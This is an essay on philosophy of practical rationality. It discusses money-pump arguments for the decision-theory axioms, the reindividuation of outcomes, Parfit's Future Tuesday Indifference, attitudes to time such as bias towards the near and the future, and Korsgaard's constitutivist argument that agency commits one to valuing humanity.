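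The argument works only if the collector will pay something to act on each of her preferences, takes whatever she prefers at each step, and does not look ahead. Filipović points out that someone who follows the economist Herbert Simon's advice to "satisfice", and settles for the first option that is good enough, could have the same cycle of preferences and escape the pump. Now suppose the collector does look ahead, and knows that the dealer will make these three offers and leave as soon as she refuses one. She can work out that if she held *B*, she would trade it for *A*. Accepting *B* in exchange for *C* would therefore lead her to *A*, and she prefers *C* to *A*, so she would refuse. She would make only the first trade, paying one dollar for a print she prefers to the one she had. Defenders of the argument have designed other series of offers that also exploit agents who look ahead.

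Critics add that money pumps hardly ever happen. Filipović cites a review by Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig of more than 100 studies of people violating the axioms, which found no evidence of anyone exploiting them in this way. But the argument doesn't have to depend on money pumps actually happening. The collector herself would rather have *A* than *A* and three dollars less, yet acting on her preferences one by one leaves her with *A* and three dollars less. That is a good reason to think her preferences conflict. But it gives her no reason to give up any particular one of the three, and the same argument would apply to a poisoner with cyclical preferences among his victims.

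### Critics of completeness and independence

The case against cycles does not carry over easily to the other axioms. The economist Robert Aumann, who developed a version of the theory without completeness in 1962, thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom. A graduate might be unable to decide between a job as a teacher and a job as a nurse. If she were indifferent, an extra hundred dollars a year for teaching would settle the matter. If she still can't decide with the extra money, she is not indifferent, and since she doesn't prefer either job, she has no ranking of the two.

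A trader might try to exploit the graduate. She has the better-paid teaching job and no preference against swapping it for nursing, so she swaps. She then has no preference against swapping nursing for the teaching job at the ordinary salary, so she swaps again and ends up a hundred dollars a year worse off. But her preferences don't require her to make either swap, whereas the collector preferred every trade she made. The graduate can protect herself by refusing any option that she ranks below one she has already given up. Defenders of completeness object that her choice then depends on her past, so two people with the same tastes and options may have to choose differently. It is hard to see why this dependence is irrational, since people often have to take account of what they have already done.

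The French economist Allais published the best-known difficulty for independence in 1953. In a version with dollars, people first choose between a million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million, and many of the same people choose the chance of five million. No utility function fits both choices. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × *u*(one million) is greater than 0.10 × *u*(five million), and the second implies that it is smaller.

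Some critics think these people are reasonable. Lara Buchak, for instance, argues that a rational person may care about how a gamble's good and bad outcomes are spread, as well as about their average. Someone who chooses this way can also lose money. Suppose her ticket gives her an 11 per cent chance of reaching a final round, where she will receive a million. She pays a dollar to exchange it for a ticket that gives her ten chances in eleven of five million in the final round, because she prefers a 10 per cent chance of five million overall to an 11 per cent chance of one million. But if she reaches the final round, she would rather have a certain million, so she pays another dollar to change back. Defenders of such choices answer that she could make a plan at the start and keep to it. The objection depends on the premise that once she reaches the final round she should ignore the risks she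 has already run, and a person who rejects independence has no obvious reason to accept that.

We can also defend both the axiom and the people who seem to violate it. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million may feel much worse than simply winning nothing. If we count these as different outcomes, the two choices no longer conflict. Leonard Savage, who in 1954 extended the theory to cases where the agent must rely on her own credences for the probabilities, wanted a description of the outcomes to include everything that matters to her. Broome's objection to moderate Humeans concerns what happens once we allow outcomes to be described this way.

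### Maurice stays at home

Broome imagines a man called Maurice choosing how to spend his time. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, because cities bore him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains just to stay at home. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, because he sees going to Rome as cultured. With *H* for home, *R* for Rome and *M* for mountaineering, his preferences are *H* ≻ *R* ≻ *M* ≻ *H*, which is a cycle. Yet he can give a sensible explanation for each preference.

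We can remove the cycle by dividing one outcome into two. Let *H*₁ be staying at home having declined Rome, and *H*₂ staying at home having declined the mountains. Maurice's preferences are then *H*₁ ≻ *R* ≻ *M* ≻ *H*₂, which is transitive. Philosophers call this reindividuation, and it often seems right. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recalls a case from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest would choose a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. But between the two apples, she takes the small one to leave the big one for her host. Few people would accuse her of inconsistency, because taking the big apple is rude only when it leaves her host with the small one.

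But the same method works for everyone. If an agent prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C*, and *C* to *A*, we can split *A* into *A*₁, "*A* when the alternative is *B*", and *A*₂, "*A* when the alternative is *C*". Her preferences become *A*₁ ≻ *B* ≻ *C* ≻ *A*₂, which has no cycle. Filipović's example is Herb, an investor who prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is also on offer. If Herb may treat buying Fiat when he could have bought Volkswagen as a separate outcome, he is as consistent as Maurice. If everyone may separate outcomes this way, the transitivity requirement doesn't rule out any preferences.

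Broome concludes that there must be limits on which outcomes count as different. One option is to count two outcomes as distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Another is to let Herb distinguish as many outcomes as he likes, but require him to be indifferent between those that don't differ in such a way. Broome thinks these amount to much the same condition. Either way, it would be irrational for Herb to prefer Fiat-beside-Renault to Fiat-beside-Volkswagen, whatever his other preferences are. But a Humean believes that no preference is irrational on its own, so she can't accept such a rule. If she rejects it, she has to let people choose in any pattern at all, as an extreme Humean does. Broome therefore considers moderate Humeanism unstable.

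The rule Broome wants is modest. It might require Herb to be indifferent between two ways of buying the same shares, yet have no bearing on Hume's man who would destroy the world to avoid a scratched finger. But Humeans have usually argued from a general principle about what reason can do. If reason can forbid even one preference by itself, they need another argument that it can't forbid preferring the world's destruction.

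### What the Humean can reply

James Dreier, who finds the Humean view very attractive, tries to rescue it in *Rational preference* (1996). Maurice can never choose between *H*₁ and *M*, because staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering is *H*₂. But he can ask himself whether he would prefer staying at home to mountaineering if there were nothing cowardly about it. Dreier calls the answer a non-practical preference. Since Maurice prefers *H*₁ to *R* and *R* to *M*, transitivity requires him to prefer *H*₁ to *M*. His preferences are in order if he does, but he is irrational if he doesn't, or if he had never noticed the cycle and does not care which alternative he is turning down. Transitivity therefore still rules out some combinations of preferences after reindividuation.

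Mamou objects that reasonable people can fail this test. Mauricette prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city, but she prefers home to Rome because being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her cycle is the same as Maurice's, yet she has no wish to stay at home rather than ski, even in imagination. Dreier could answer that the test should follow the distinction a person actually draws. Mauricette distinguishes two outcomes in Rome but only one at home, so the question is whether she would prefer Rome without the homesickness to staying at home, and presumably she would.

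Herb is a harder case for Dreier because he may pass Dreier's test. Filipović points out that Herb could easily prefer Fiat-beside-Renault to Volkswagen, which would make his preferences transitive by that test, though they still look circular. The moderate Humean has some room to reply. If Herb cares only about his return, as Filipović also stipulates, he is failing to take the means to his end, since the expected returns on three shares can't be ranked in a circle. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* Broome lists a means-end rule of this sort among the constraints that moderate Humeans accept. If Herb does care, for its own sake, which shares are next to Fiat on the list, he has a very odd final goal, and a Humean should be willing to call it odd without calling it irrational.

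This reply preserves the claim that no final goal is irrational, but it means that people violate transitivity only if they don't care about the distinctions that would make their choices consistent. An observer who sees Maurice make his three choices can't tell whether his preferences violate transitivity without finding out what matters to him.

Mamou defends the Humean differently, by arguing that decision theory starts from a description of the options that already includes everything the agent cares about. A textbook problem about drawing coloured balls for money, for example, assumes that the agent doesn't also enjoy some of the colours. Maurice can say that cowardice matters to him or that it doesn't, but not both. Once he has chosen, his preferences are either transitive or not. Mamou thinks which description is correct is a question for a separate theory, which nobody has yet worked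 out.

Whether preferences count as inconsistent depends heavily on that separate theory of when two options are the same. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Most subjects prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same options are described as 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody dies, most prefer the gamble. Psychologists usually call this inconsistent. Mamou notes that the charge assumes that "saved" and "not dead" mean the same thing to the subjects. If the agent's own concerns always settle whether two options are the same, almost anyone can escape criticism. If something else settles it, Filipović objects, then the criticism Humeans wanted to base on consistency rests on the additional theory instead.

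Mamou concludes that Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory does not solve the problem, even though in that theory dividing an outcome more finely does not change its value. The value of staying at home is the average of its values with and without cowardice, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose home is worth 10 to Maurice without cowardice and 2 with it, Rome is worth 8 and mountaineering 5. If each version of staying at home is equally likely, home is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, which puts it between Rome and mountaineering, so there is no cycle. But Maurice knows which alternative he is turning down, so he values home at 10 when the alternative is Rome and at 2 when it is mountaineering.

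The money pump does not settle which distinctions are legitimate either. Suppose Maurice has a place on a mountaineering trip. He pays to exchange it for a trip to Rome, then pays again to stay at home. When someone offers him the mountains, staying at home becomes cowardly, so he pays a third time and is back where he began. Broome thinks this is no evidence of irrationality, because the last offer spoiled what Maurice had, as if someone had stolen his shirt and sold it back to him. That seems right about Maurice, but Herb could say the same about his Fiat shares. Filipović (2023), in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, concludes that Humeans who adopt Mamou's solution can't also use money pumps to justify the axioms.

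Broome's view has a difficulty too, because he needs to say which differences are good enough to make two outcomes distinct. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of Fiat-beside-Volkswagen doesn't also make for a different outcome. If feeling silly doesn't make a difference, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore something that bothers him. Filipović would rather count staying at home as one outcome and accept that transitivity is required only in some situations. But consistency alone can't determine which situations those are.

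### Norms about ends

In *The Authority of Reason* (1998), Jean Hampton argued that expected utility theory is not purely instrumental, because its axioms are norms about how a person's ends should fit together. The advice to take effective means to one's ends includes no such norms.

The continuity axiom is a good illustration. Suppose a mother prefers two dollars to one dollar, and one dollar to the death of her child. The axiom requires that, for some probability short of certainty, she be indifferent between keeping one dollar and a gamble that gives her two dollars with that probability and otherwise kills the child. If she would refuse every such gamble, however small the risk, she violates continuity because she gives one end absolute priority over another. She may still be excellent at finding means to keep her child safe. Defenders of the axiom point out that parents drive across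 town with their children to save a few dollars. That suggests few people have such priorities, but it doesn't show that having them would be irrational.

Moderate Humeans can accept part of Hampton's charge. They never claimed that rationality was only about means, and the axioms, like the means-end requirement, specify no goal. They can also follow Stephen Darwall, who, according to Kiesewetter and Worsnip, treated the principles of decision theory as demands for coherence that don't affect what anyone has reason to do. On this view, a murderer who maximises his expected utility would be coherent without having any reason to kill. Even so, a demand for coherence can restrict what a person may care about, as in the case of the mother who will take no risks.

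The economist Mark Machina described another mother, who has one treat and two children. She is indifferent between giving it to her daughter and giving it to her son, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. This violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options is as good as each of them. The obvious defence is that "my son gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "my son gets the treat because I picked him". Most people will accept that distinction and reject Herb's. If they do so because they think fairness is worth caring about and Fiat's position on a list is not, they are judging ends, and that judgement does not come from the axioms.

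## Goals that seem irrational in themselves

A single clear counterexample would refute the claim that no final goal is irrational. It would have to be someone with consistent preferences and no relevant false beliefs, because Humeans can already explain what is wrong with people whose preferences are inconsistent or whose relevant beliefs are false. Philosophers have invented several characters to fit this description.

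### Mud, radios and blades of grass

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, not for anything, but just because he wants it. Anscombe thinks a listener who took him seriously would keep asking questions, such as whether the mud stands for something or whether there is something delightful about it. If he answers no to every such question, the listener no longer understands what he means by "want". Calling his desire irrational would mean granting that he has it and objecting that he shouldn't, but Anscombe's charge is that the desire is unintelligible, because she doubts that we can make sense of him as having it. If she is right, his case doesn't show that a final goal can be irrational, because he may not have a final goal.

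In a 1993 paper, Warren Quinn imagined a man in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and silence doesn't bother him. Quinn argued that this state gives him no reason to turn on a radio, even though it makes his behaviour easy to predict. A Humean may reply that this is more like a tic than a goal. We could make it more like a goal by adding that he loves the moment when a radio comes on, but then turning radios on no longer seems pointless. Any such example faces the same difficulty, because we can doubt that the character has a goal until we explain what he sees in it, and explaining that makes the goal start to look reasonable.

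In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes a clever man who supports himself by solving hard mathematical problems for a fee, and whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and well-kept lawns. Rawls would first look for another explanation, such as a neurosis that makes the man avoid company. But if the man really enjoys counting grass and nothing else, and nothing can change him, Rawls accepts that a life spent counting grass is good for him. We may pity the man, but it is hard to point to a mistake he is making.

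In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) argues that some desires are irrational, though he thinks most odd ones are not. In his view, liking cold showers can't be irrational, nor can hating the squeak of chalk while tolerating very similar squeaks. Thomas Nagel imagined someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon because he likes the idea, and Parfit calls this an excellent whim. He also defends couples said to have leapt off cliffs at the height of their ecstasy, because they wanted their lives to end at the best point. For Parfit, a desire is irrational if its object is in no respect worth wanting, or is worth avoiding. His simplest example is a man who wants to suffer great pain at some future time, although he knows that he won't enjoy it and that it won't ease any guilt or do him any other good. Parfit uses "irrational" to mean open to rational criticism, which is a matter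 of degree, so he isn't claiming that everyone with such a desire is mad.

### Future Tuesday Indifference

Parfit thinks that preferences among pains and pleasures are the ones most plausibly called irrational. Someone isn't irrational for finding a dentist's drill more painful than an injection. But if he has to undergo one of them and prefers the one that will hurt him more, his preference needs an explanation, such as a wish to do penance or to toughen himself. Parfit's best-known case rules out all such explanations.

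Parfit imagines a hedonist who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences. He cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. During each Tuesday, he cares in the normal way about what is happening to him. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday, and he would always accept agony on a future Tuesday to avoid even a slight pain on another day. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. He has no other belief that might help to justify his indifference, which is simply a fact about him.

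Parfit concludes that this pattern of concern is irrational. The man prefers the agony only because it will be on a Tuesday. That is no reason to prefer it, and it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.

Parfit argues that a pattern of concern can be irrational because it draws an arbitrary line. One of his examples is a man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about anything later. This man would accept three weeks of pain thirteen months from now to avoid two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because he counts the three later weeks as only one and a half. Another example is a "within-a-mile altruist", who gives generously to flood victims less than a mile from his home but cares little about victims a mile and a quarter away. Parfit allows, however, that someone who cares about nobody else may be deplorable without being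 irrational. The altruist could therefore escape this criticism by ceasing to care about his neighbours too, just as an inconsistent person can become consistent by dropping a good principle.

Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, uses a simpler character, Garfield, to examine the charge of arbitrariness. Garfield would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday, although pain feels the same to him every day. He is even relieved to learn that a childhood accident he had forgotten happened on a Tuesday. The argument against him starts from the premise that a rational person's preferences don't respond to arbitrary differences. A difference is arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer one thing to another, and the day of the week gives no such reason. The argument doesn't apply to people who prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla,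 because they usually have a reason, which is that they like the taste more.

A Humean will reject the premise, since she thinks nobody needs a reason for a final preference. The philosopher Meghan Sullivan has called the premise an elementary requirement of consistency, which would make it hard for moderate Humeans to reject. Podgorski disagrees. A man's preferences conflict if he prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas, and bananas to apples, but not if he merely prefers apples to oranges for no reason. Podgorski seems right, which limits what Parfit's case can show. If the hedonist is irrational, he is substantively irrational, and a Humean who thinks only incoherence is irrational can find him very strange without changing her view.

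### Does he mind when Tuesday comes?

The American philosopher Sharon Street defended the man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She thinks he seems less obviously irrational once we imagine him in detail, starting with whether his attitude changes when Tuesday comes. Richard Yetter Chappell describes her two versions of the man in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

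In one version, his attitude changes at midnight, as Parfit's description implies. He calmly books the operation on Monday for the next day, then wakes up horrified and would cancel it if he could. If he foresees this on Monday, he may have to arrange for someone to lock the hospital doors, and on Tuesday he will look for a way out. Street describes such a man as effectively at war with himself. A Humean can explain what is wrong with his life without criticising his goal, because someone who spends each Tuesday trying to undo Monday's plans will achieve less of what he wants. But his attitudes at any one moment fit together, so he isn't incoherent in the way the poisoner who won't buy poison is.

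In the other version, he doesn't mind the pain even while he is in it, and he has no regrets on Wednesday. Street calls this man Indy, and imagines that some bizarre evolutionary history made him this way. Every Tuesday he becomes detached from any pain he feels, like a monk walking over hot coals. If so, we may doubt that he really suffers on Tuesdays. His choice of operation then begins to look sensible, and although he is alien to us, he seems to have made no mistake.

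Street generalises from Indy to what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, imagined agents who have bizarre values but no inconsistencies or false beliefs. Rawls's grass counter could be one, as could Hume's man who would destroy the world to avoid a scratched finger. The hardest case, which she takes from Allan Gibbard, is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer and pursues this goal with perfect consistency. Street holds that what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own values, so she accepts that this Caligula has most reason to torture people, though everyone else may still have excellent reasons to stop him. The charge of arbitrariness doesn't apply to him, because he draws no line between one day and another or between near and distant victims, so anyone who thinks he is irrational has to object to the goal itself.

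But the case of Indy does little to make Caligula easier to accept. Indy seems reasonable because his Tuesday pains may not be so bad for him, in which case his choices serve a concern that most people share. This explanation doesn't extend to Caligula, whose victims suffer in the ordinary way.

Chappell doubts that Indy is an example of Future Tuesday Indifference. If someone shut Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one day that he no longer minded pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. He may be responding to a change in how pain feels that happens to coincide with Tuesdays. Chappell therefore proposes a third reading, on which the man's psychology is the same all week and he is indifferent to Tuesday pain because it is on a Tuesday. If he wrongly thought it was Wednesday, his pain would be as agonising as on any other day.

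Chappell then offers Indy a choice in which a machine will cause him either intense suffering on Tuesday or moderate suffering on Wednesday. Before the Tuesday suffering, the machine would brainwash him into thinking it is Wednesday, so that he couldn't detach himself and would feel the pain fully. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to future Tuesdays, only to pains that wouldn't bother him. If he chooses the intense suffering, his detachment no longer makes the choice reasonable, because the brainwashing prevents it.

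On the third reading, the man knows exactly what the machine will do when he makes his choice, even though he will suffer in it only because someone will have deceived him about the date. His choice therefore can't be excused on the ground that he won't really suffer, and in that respect Chappell's reading restores Parfit's case. But it doesn't add an argument that the choice is irrational. Chappell relies on how the choice seems, and Street could answer that this man is also coherent, only more alien than Indy. The case is again as strong as Parfit thought for people who share his reaction, but it gives a Humean no new reason to share it.

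### Bias towards the near

Presumably nobody is indifferent to future Tuesdays, so reactions to such a bizarre case may not be worth much. Parfit compares this indifference with an attitude he thinks is extremely common, the bias towards the near, which is caring less about a pain or pleasure simply because it is further in the future. In *Interview with Derek Parfit*, Parfit (1995) says that if postponing an ordeal will make it worse, that is a reason not to postpone it, and the delay itself is no reason to postpone it.

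The word "simply" excludes many ordinary cases of impatience. In the Stanford marshmallow experiment, researchers told children they could eat one marshmallow immediately or wait fifteen minutes and have two. The children who didn't wait look biased towards the near, but *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* (Phillips 2021) notes that this reading was later questioned, because many of them came from poor homes and seem to have doubted that the second marshmallow would arrive. A child who doubts this has a good reason to eat the first one.

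Bias towards the near can also make people change their minds. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit describes deciding to wrench a plaster off his leg in five minutes, then changing his mind when the moment comes and easing it off hair by hair. Suppose a woman can have either a reward worth 60 to her on 1 May or one worth 100 on 1 June. She divides the value of each reward by one plus the number of months until she would get it. On 1 March the rewards count for 60/3 = 20 and 100/4 = 25, so she plans to wait for the larger one. On 1 May they count for 60 and 100/2 = 50, so she takes the smaller one. Her preference reverses in mid-April, although she has learned nothing new about either reward.

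The economist Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that only one form of discounting always avoids such reversals. It multiplies the value of a reward by *k*^*t*, where *t* is the delay and *k* is a constant (Callender 2022, *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*). Suppose the woman had halved the value of a reward for each month of delay. The rewards would have been worth 60/4 = 15 and 100/8 = 12.5 to her on 1 March, and 60 and 50 on 1 May, so she would have preferred the smaller reward on both dates. Many economists regard this form as rational because other forms leave people open to exploitation, but philosophers commonly regard any discounting for time alone as irrational.

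Strotz's result gives Humeans a way to criticise the woman whose preference reverses, but not the woman who always prefers the smaller reward. Parfit's example of the second kind of person is Proximus, who knows all the facts, thinks clearly, and doesn't regret caring more about the near future. He often postpones pains even though he knows this will make them worse. Parfit thinks the best objection is that a later pain is just as painful. But people who think rationality requires everyone to pursue their own interests can't use this objection, because someone else's pain is just as painful too. They have to claim that it matters who feels a pain but not when they feel it.

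### Bias towards the future

Most people do think it matters whether a pain is over. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, where he is to have a safe but very painful operation. He can't have an anaesthetic because the surgeon needs his cooperation, and afterwards a drug makes patients forget the last few hours. The nurse can't remember which of two patients he is. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, or he will have a one-hour operation later today. He hopes he has already had the ten-hour operation, though this would mean nine more hours of pain in his life. The drug makes the comparison fair, because he has only a belief about either pain and no memory of it. But the preference doesn't depend on forgetting. In a second case, he remembers a long period of pain but not how long it lasted. He would rather have suffered for five hours yesterday and be finished than have suffered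 for two and have one to go.

This is bias towards the future. It can conceal bias towards the near, since people may choose to have a pain sooner to put it behind them, and may save a pleasure for later. On his tenth birthday, Parfit decided that he would always eat the marzipan on his cake last.

One defence of caring less about past pains is that nobody can do anything about them. Parfit replies that we don't care less about other pains we can't prevent. A prisoner who knows that his captors will torture him this afternoon can't stop them, but he would still be greatly relieved if the torture were already over. So if bias towards the future is rational, it can be rational to care about when a pain occurs, and it is harder to explain what is wrong with Proximus. If the bias is irrational, a great many people are irrational and few of them have noticed.

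Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, shares the feeling that this bias is permissible but gives an argument against it. Suppose a patient is also averse to risk, so she will accept slightly more pain on average to bring her best and worst outcomes closer together. On Monday she learns that she is equally likely to have either of two courses of surgery. The early course involves four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday, and the late course three hours on Thursday. As before, she will forget any operation soon after having it.

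On Monday the hospital offers her a pill that will shorten Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthen it by 31 minutes if she is on the late one. She takes it because it narrows the difference in total pain between the two courses from two hours to one, though it adds one minute of pain on average. On Wednesday, when she does not know whether she had an operation the day before, she is offered another pill. It will add 30 minutes to Thursday's pain if she is on the early course and remove 30 minutes if she is on the late one.

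| Pain still to come on Thursday | No pills | First pill only | Both pills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early course | 60 minutes | 31 minutes | 61 minutes |
| Late course | 180 minutes | 211 minutes | 181 minutes |

By now she is concerned mainly with the pain still to come. The second pill narrows the gap between 31 and 211 minutes without changing the average, so she takes it too. Whichever course she is on, she ends up with one more minute of pain and no benefit. Dougherty compares her to the victim of a money pump and calls her a pain pump. Without her bias towards the future she would have refused the second pill, because the early course was already worse when Tuesday's pain is counted, and the pill adds to it.

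*Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* describes this combination of attitudes as rationally impermissible. But the patient could avoid the problem by giving up either her bias towards the future or her aversion to risk, so more argument is needed to show that the bias is at fault. Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, gives an example that doesn't involve risk. Victoria counts past pains and pleasures at a fifth of the value of future ones. On Friday she considers how to spend an hour the next day. Sunbathing is worth 10 to her. Mowing the lawn would involve discomfort worth minus 10 but leave her with a lawn worth 15, for a total of 5, so she decides to sunbathe. Once the hour is over, its pleasure counts for only 2. The discomfort of mowing would also count for only 2, while the lawn would still be worth 15, so mowing would now total 13. Victoria therefore regrets a choice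 that she thinks was right when she made it. Dougherty finds this irrational, but admits that not all his readers do.

Phillips argues that bias towards the future is neither rational nor irrational. On this view, we can assess a preference as rational or irrational only if the person could in principle think about both alternatives and work out which is worth more to her. If she can't imagine sitting on a round square or standing on a round triangle, for example, it makes no sense to call a preference between them rational. With pains and pleasures, Phillips adds, she must be able to imagine the relevant features from the inside, as her own experiences. Bias towards the future seems not to meet this condition, because ten hours of surgery presumably feel the same from the inside whether they are past or future, so imagining them doesn't reveal the difference that the patient cares about.

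If Phillips is right, nobody has to explain why bias towards the future is rational when bias towards the near is not, but the requirement seems too strong. A patient who can imagine how much the surgery hurts and knows that it is over seems to have all she needs to compare the alternatives. Her bias also seems open to rational criticism if it leads her to take a pill that, combined with the one she has already taken, guarantees her more pain.

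### How common the bias is, and what intuitions can establish

The first experiment on bias towards the future that Callender knows of is by Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson (2008). They asked people what would be fair pay for five hours of data entry. Those who imagined doing the work in a month's time wanted about $125 on average, while those who imagined having done it a month earlier wanted about $62. The difference disappeared when each person judged both cases, which suggests that people didn't consider it justified.

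Callender also cites a 2020 study by Lee and colleagues, who found that the preference in Parfit's hospital case is weaker than philosophers often suppose. Adults and children aged seven or over preferred pain to be in the past when the amounts were equal, but typically not when the past pain was greater. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, however, found people willing to accept additional past pain to avoid future pain. They also preferred other people's pain to be in the past. This bears on David Brink's criticism, reported by Dougherty, that we lack the bias about people who aren't present. Dougherty takes this to suggest that having it about ourselves is arbitrary. According to Phillips, Latham and colleagues found in *Future bias in action* that the past's practical irrelevance explains part of the bias, but that people still showed it when they supposed they could change what had happened.

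How common an attitude is doesn't settle whether it is rational. But Podgorski finds serious weaknesses in most of the arguments for and against biases about time, and suggests that direct appeals to intuition may be the best arguments available. If so, it matters that people's preferences about past pain change with the amounts involved and with how researchers ask about them. It would also matter if, as Brink suggests, evolution gave us this bias for reasons unrelated to whether it is rational.

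An intuition can count against a theory for someone who has it. A Humean who finds Parfit's hedonist plainly irrational has to give up either that judgement or the claim that no goal is irrational. She may reasonably keep whichever she is more confident about. Dougherty points out that defenders of bias towards the future can respond to his arguments in the same way, by rejecting a premise because the conclusion is harder to believe. He thinks no single argument is likely to settle the matter, but that several together could gradually reduce their confidence.

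None of this helps with someone who lacks the intuition. Parfit's hedonist accepts every fact in Parfit's description of him. If we tell him that he has no reason to prefer agony just because it falls on a Tuesday, we only repeat a claim he doesn't accept. Our failure to persuade him doesn't show that he is right, since Carroll's Tortoise can't be persuaded of a valid conclusion either. But the Tortoise refuses a step that any argument needs, including his own. The hedonist can reason about evidence, plan his week and keep his appointments as well as anyone else, so we can't show him that he already relies on the principle he rejects.

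## Whether being an agent commits one to certain values

Parfit's hedonist can reject the principle that condemns him because nothing else he does depends on it. A philosopher who thinks some values are compulsory could therefore look for values that everyone relies on just by deciding what to do. In chess, someone who keeps moving her rooks diagonally has stopped playing, so anyone who plays must accept the rule about rooks. Similarly, if action has rules of its own, anyone who acts must accept them. Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, uses the name "constitutivism" for views that try to ground norms in what is constitutive of action and agency. He attributes their growing popularity mostly to Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman.

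Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, points out that constitutivists must show both that the norms of rationality and morality follow from what it is to be an agent and that agency isn't optional in the way chess is. He uses "agent" to mean someone who can shape her conduct in response to reasons, give reasons, and ask others for theirs.

### Kant's universal law

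One version of Kant's categorical imperative requires people to act only on maxims that they could will as a law for everyone. A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, including her purpose. Kant's best-known example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, although he knows he can't. If everyone in need of money made such promises, nobody would believe them, and he couldn't borrow this way. He therefore can't will that everyone act on his maxim while he acts on it himself. Another example is a prosperous man who never helps anyone. A world where nobody helps anyone is possible, but Kant thinks the man can't will it, because he is bound to need help at some point.

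Kant argues from freedom that people must submit to this test. A person who chooses freely has to treat a desire as a reason before she acts on it, and treating it as a reason means following some principle. But she wouldn't be free if her desires, or anything else outside her will, imposed that principle. The only remaining requirement is that the principle have the form of a law, which is what the categorical imperative requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), John Rawls, Korsgaard and others therefore read the categorical imperative as the basic standard of rational thought and action, not merely as a procedure for making decisions.

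Korsgaard thinks this argument shows that a free agent needs a law, but doesn't show whom the law must take into account. Someone who does whatever she feels like from moment to moment follows a principle of a kind, because she treats the desire of the moment as a reason. An egoist's principle covers her whole life but nobody else's. To get from this argument to morality, a Kantian has to show that the law must cover every rational being.

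Another version of the categorical imperative, the Formula of Humanity, does cover everyone. It requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means" (quoted in Korsgaard's *Fellow Creatures*). By humanity Kant means the capacity for reason, which Caligula's victims have as much as he does.

### From valuing oneself to valuing others

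Korsgaard's own argument, which she published in 1996, tries to show that anyone who acts is committed to valuing humanity. It has five steps:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To act after doing so, a person must endorse something as a reason.
2. What she endorses depends on how she sees herself, for example as a teacher, a mother or a French citizen. Korsgaard calls these descriptions practical identities.
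3. She could give up any particular identity, but she needs at least one, or she would have no reasons at all. She needs one because she is human, a being who reflects and can't act without reasons.
4. If she values anything, she must therefore value her own humanity, since it is the source of her reasons.
5. Other people are human in the same sense, so she must value their humanity too.

Critics of this derivation of morality reject step 5, though some also object to step 4. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they object that a condition of a thing's value need not be valuable itself. Medicines, for instance, are valuable only because people fall ill, but that doesn't make illness valuable. Korsgaard replies that the value of humanity is built into the activity of choosing. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, she writes that when people treat what is good for them as good absolutely,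 and so as worth pursuing, they express the value they necessarily place on themselves. But it isn't clear that everyone treats their goals this way. A stamp collector, for example, may think only that she likes stamps.

Korsgaard admits that step 5 doesn't follow from consistency alone. A consistent person may have to accept that someone else's humanity matters to him just as hers matters to her. But runners in a race can accept that their rivals have just as much reason to want to win, without gaining any reason to help them. Korsgaard therefore also argues that reasons can't be private. She borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that nobody could have a language that no one else could, even in principle, understand. She thinks reasons are like meanings in this respect, and that people who talk to each other are already reasoning together.

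Korsgaard gives the example of a man tormenting a stranger, who asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The man realises that he would not just dislike it but resent it, because he would think his tormentor had a reason to stop. If he would think so simply because he is a person, he has to admit that the stranger, also a person, gives him a reason to stop now. Korsgaard says he could miss the force of this only by hearing the question as mere noise, which he can't do if he knows the language.

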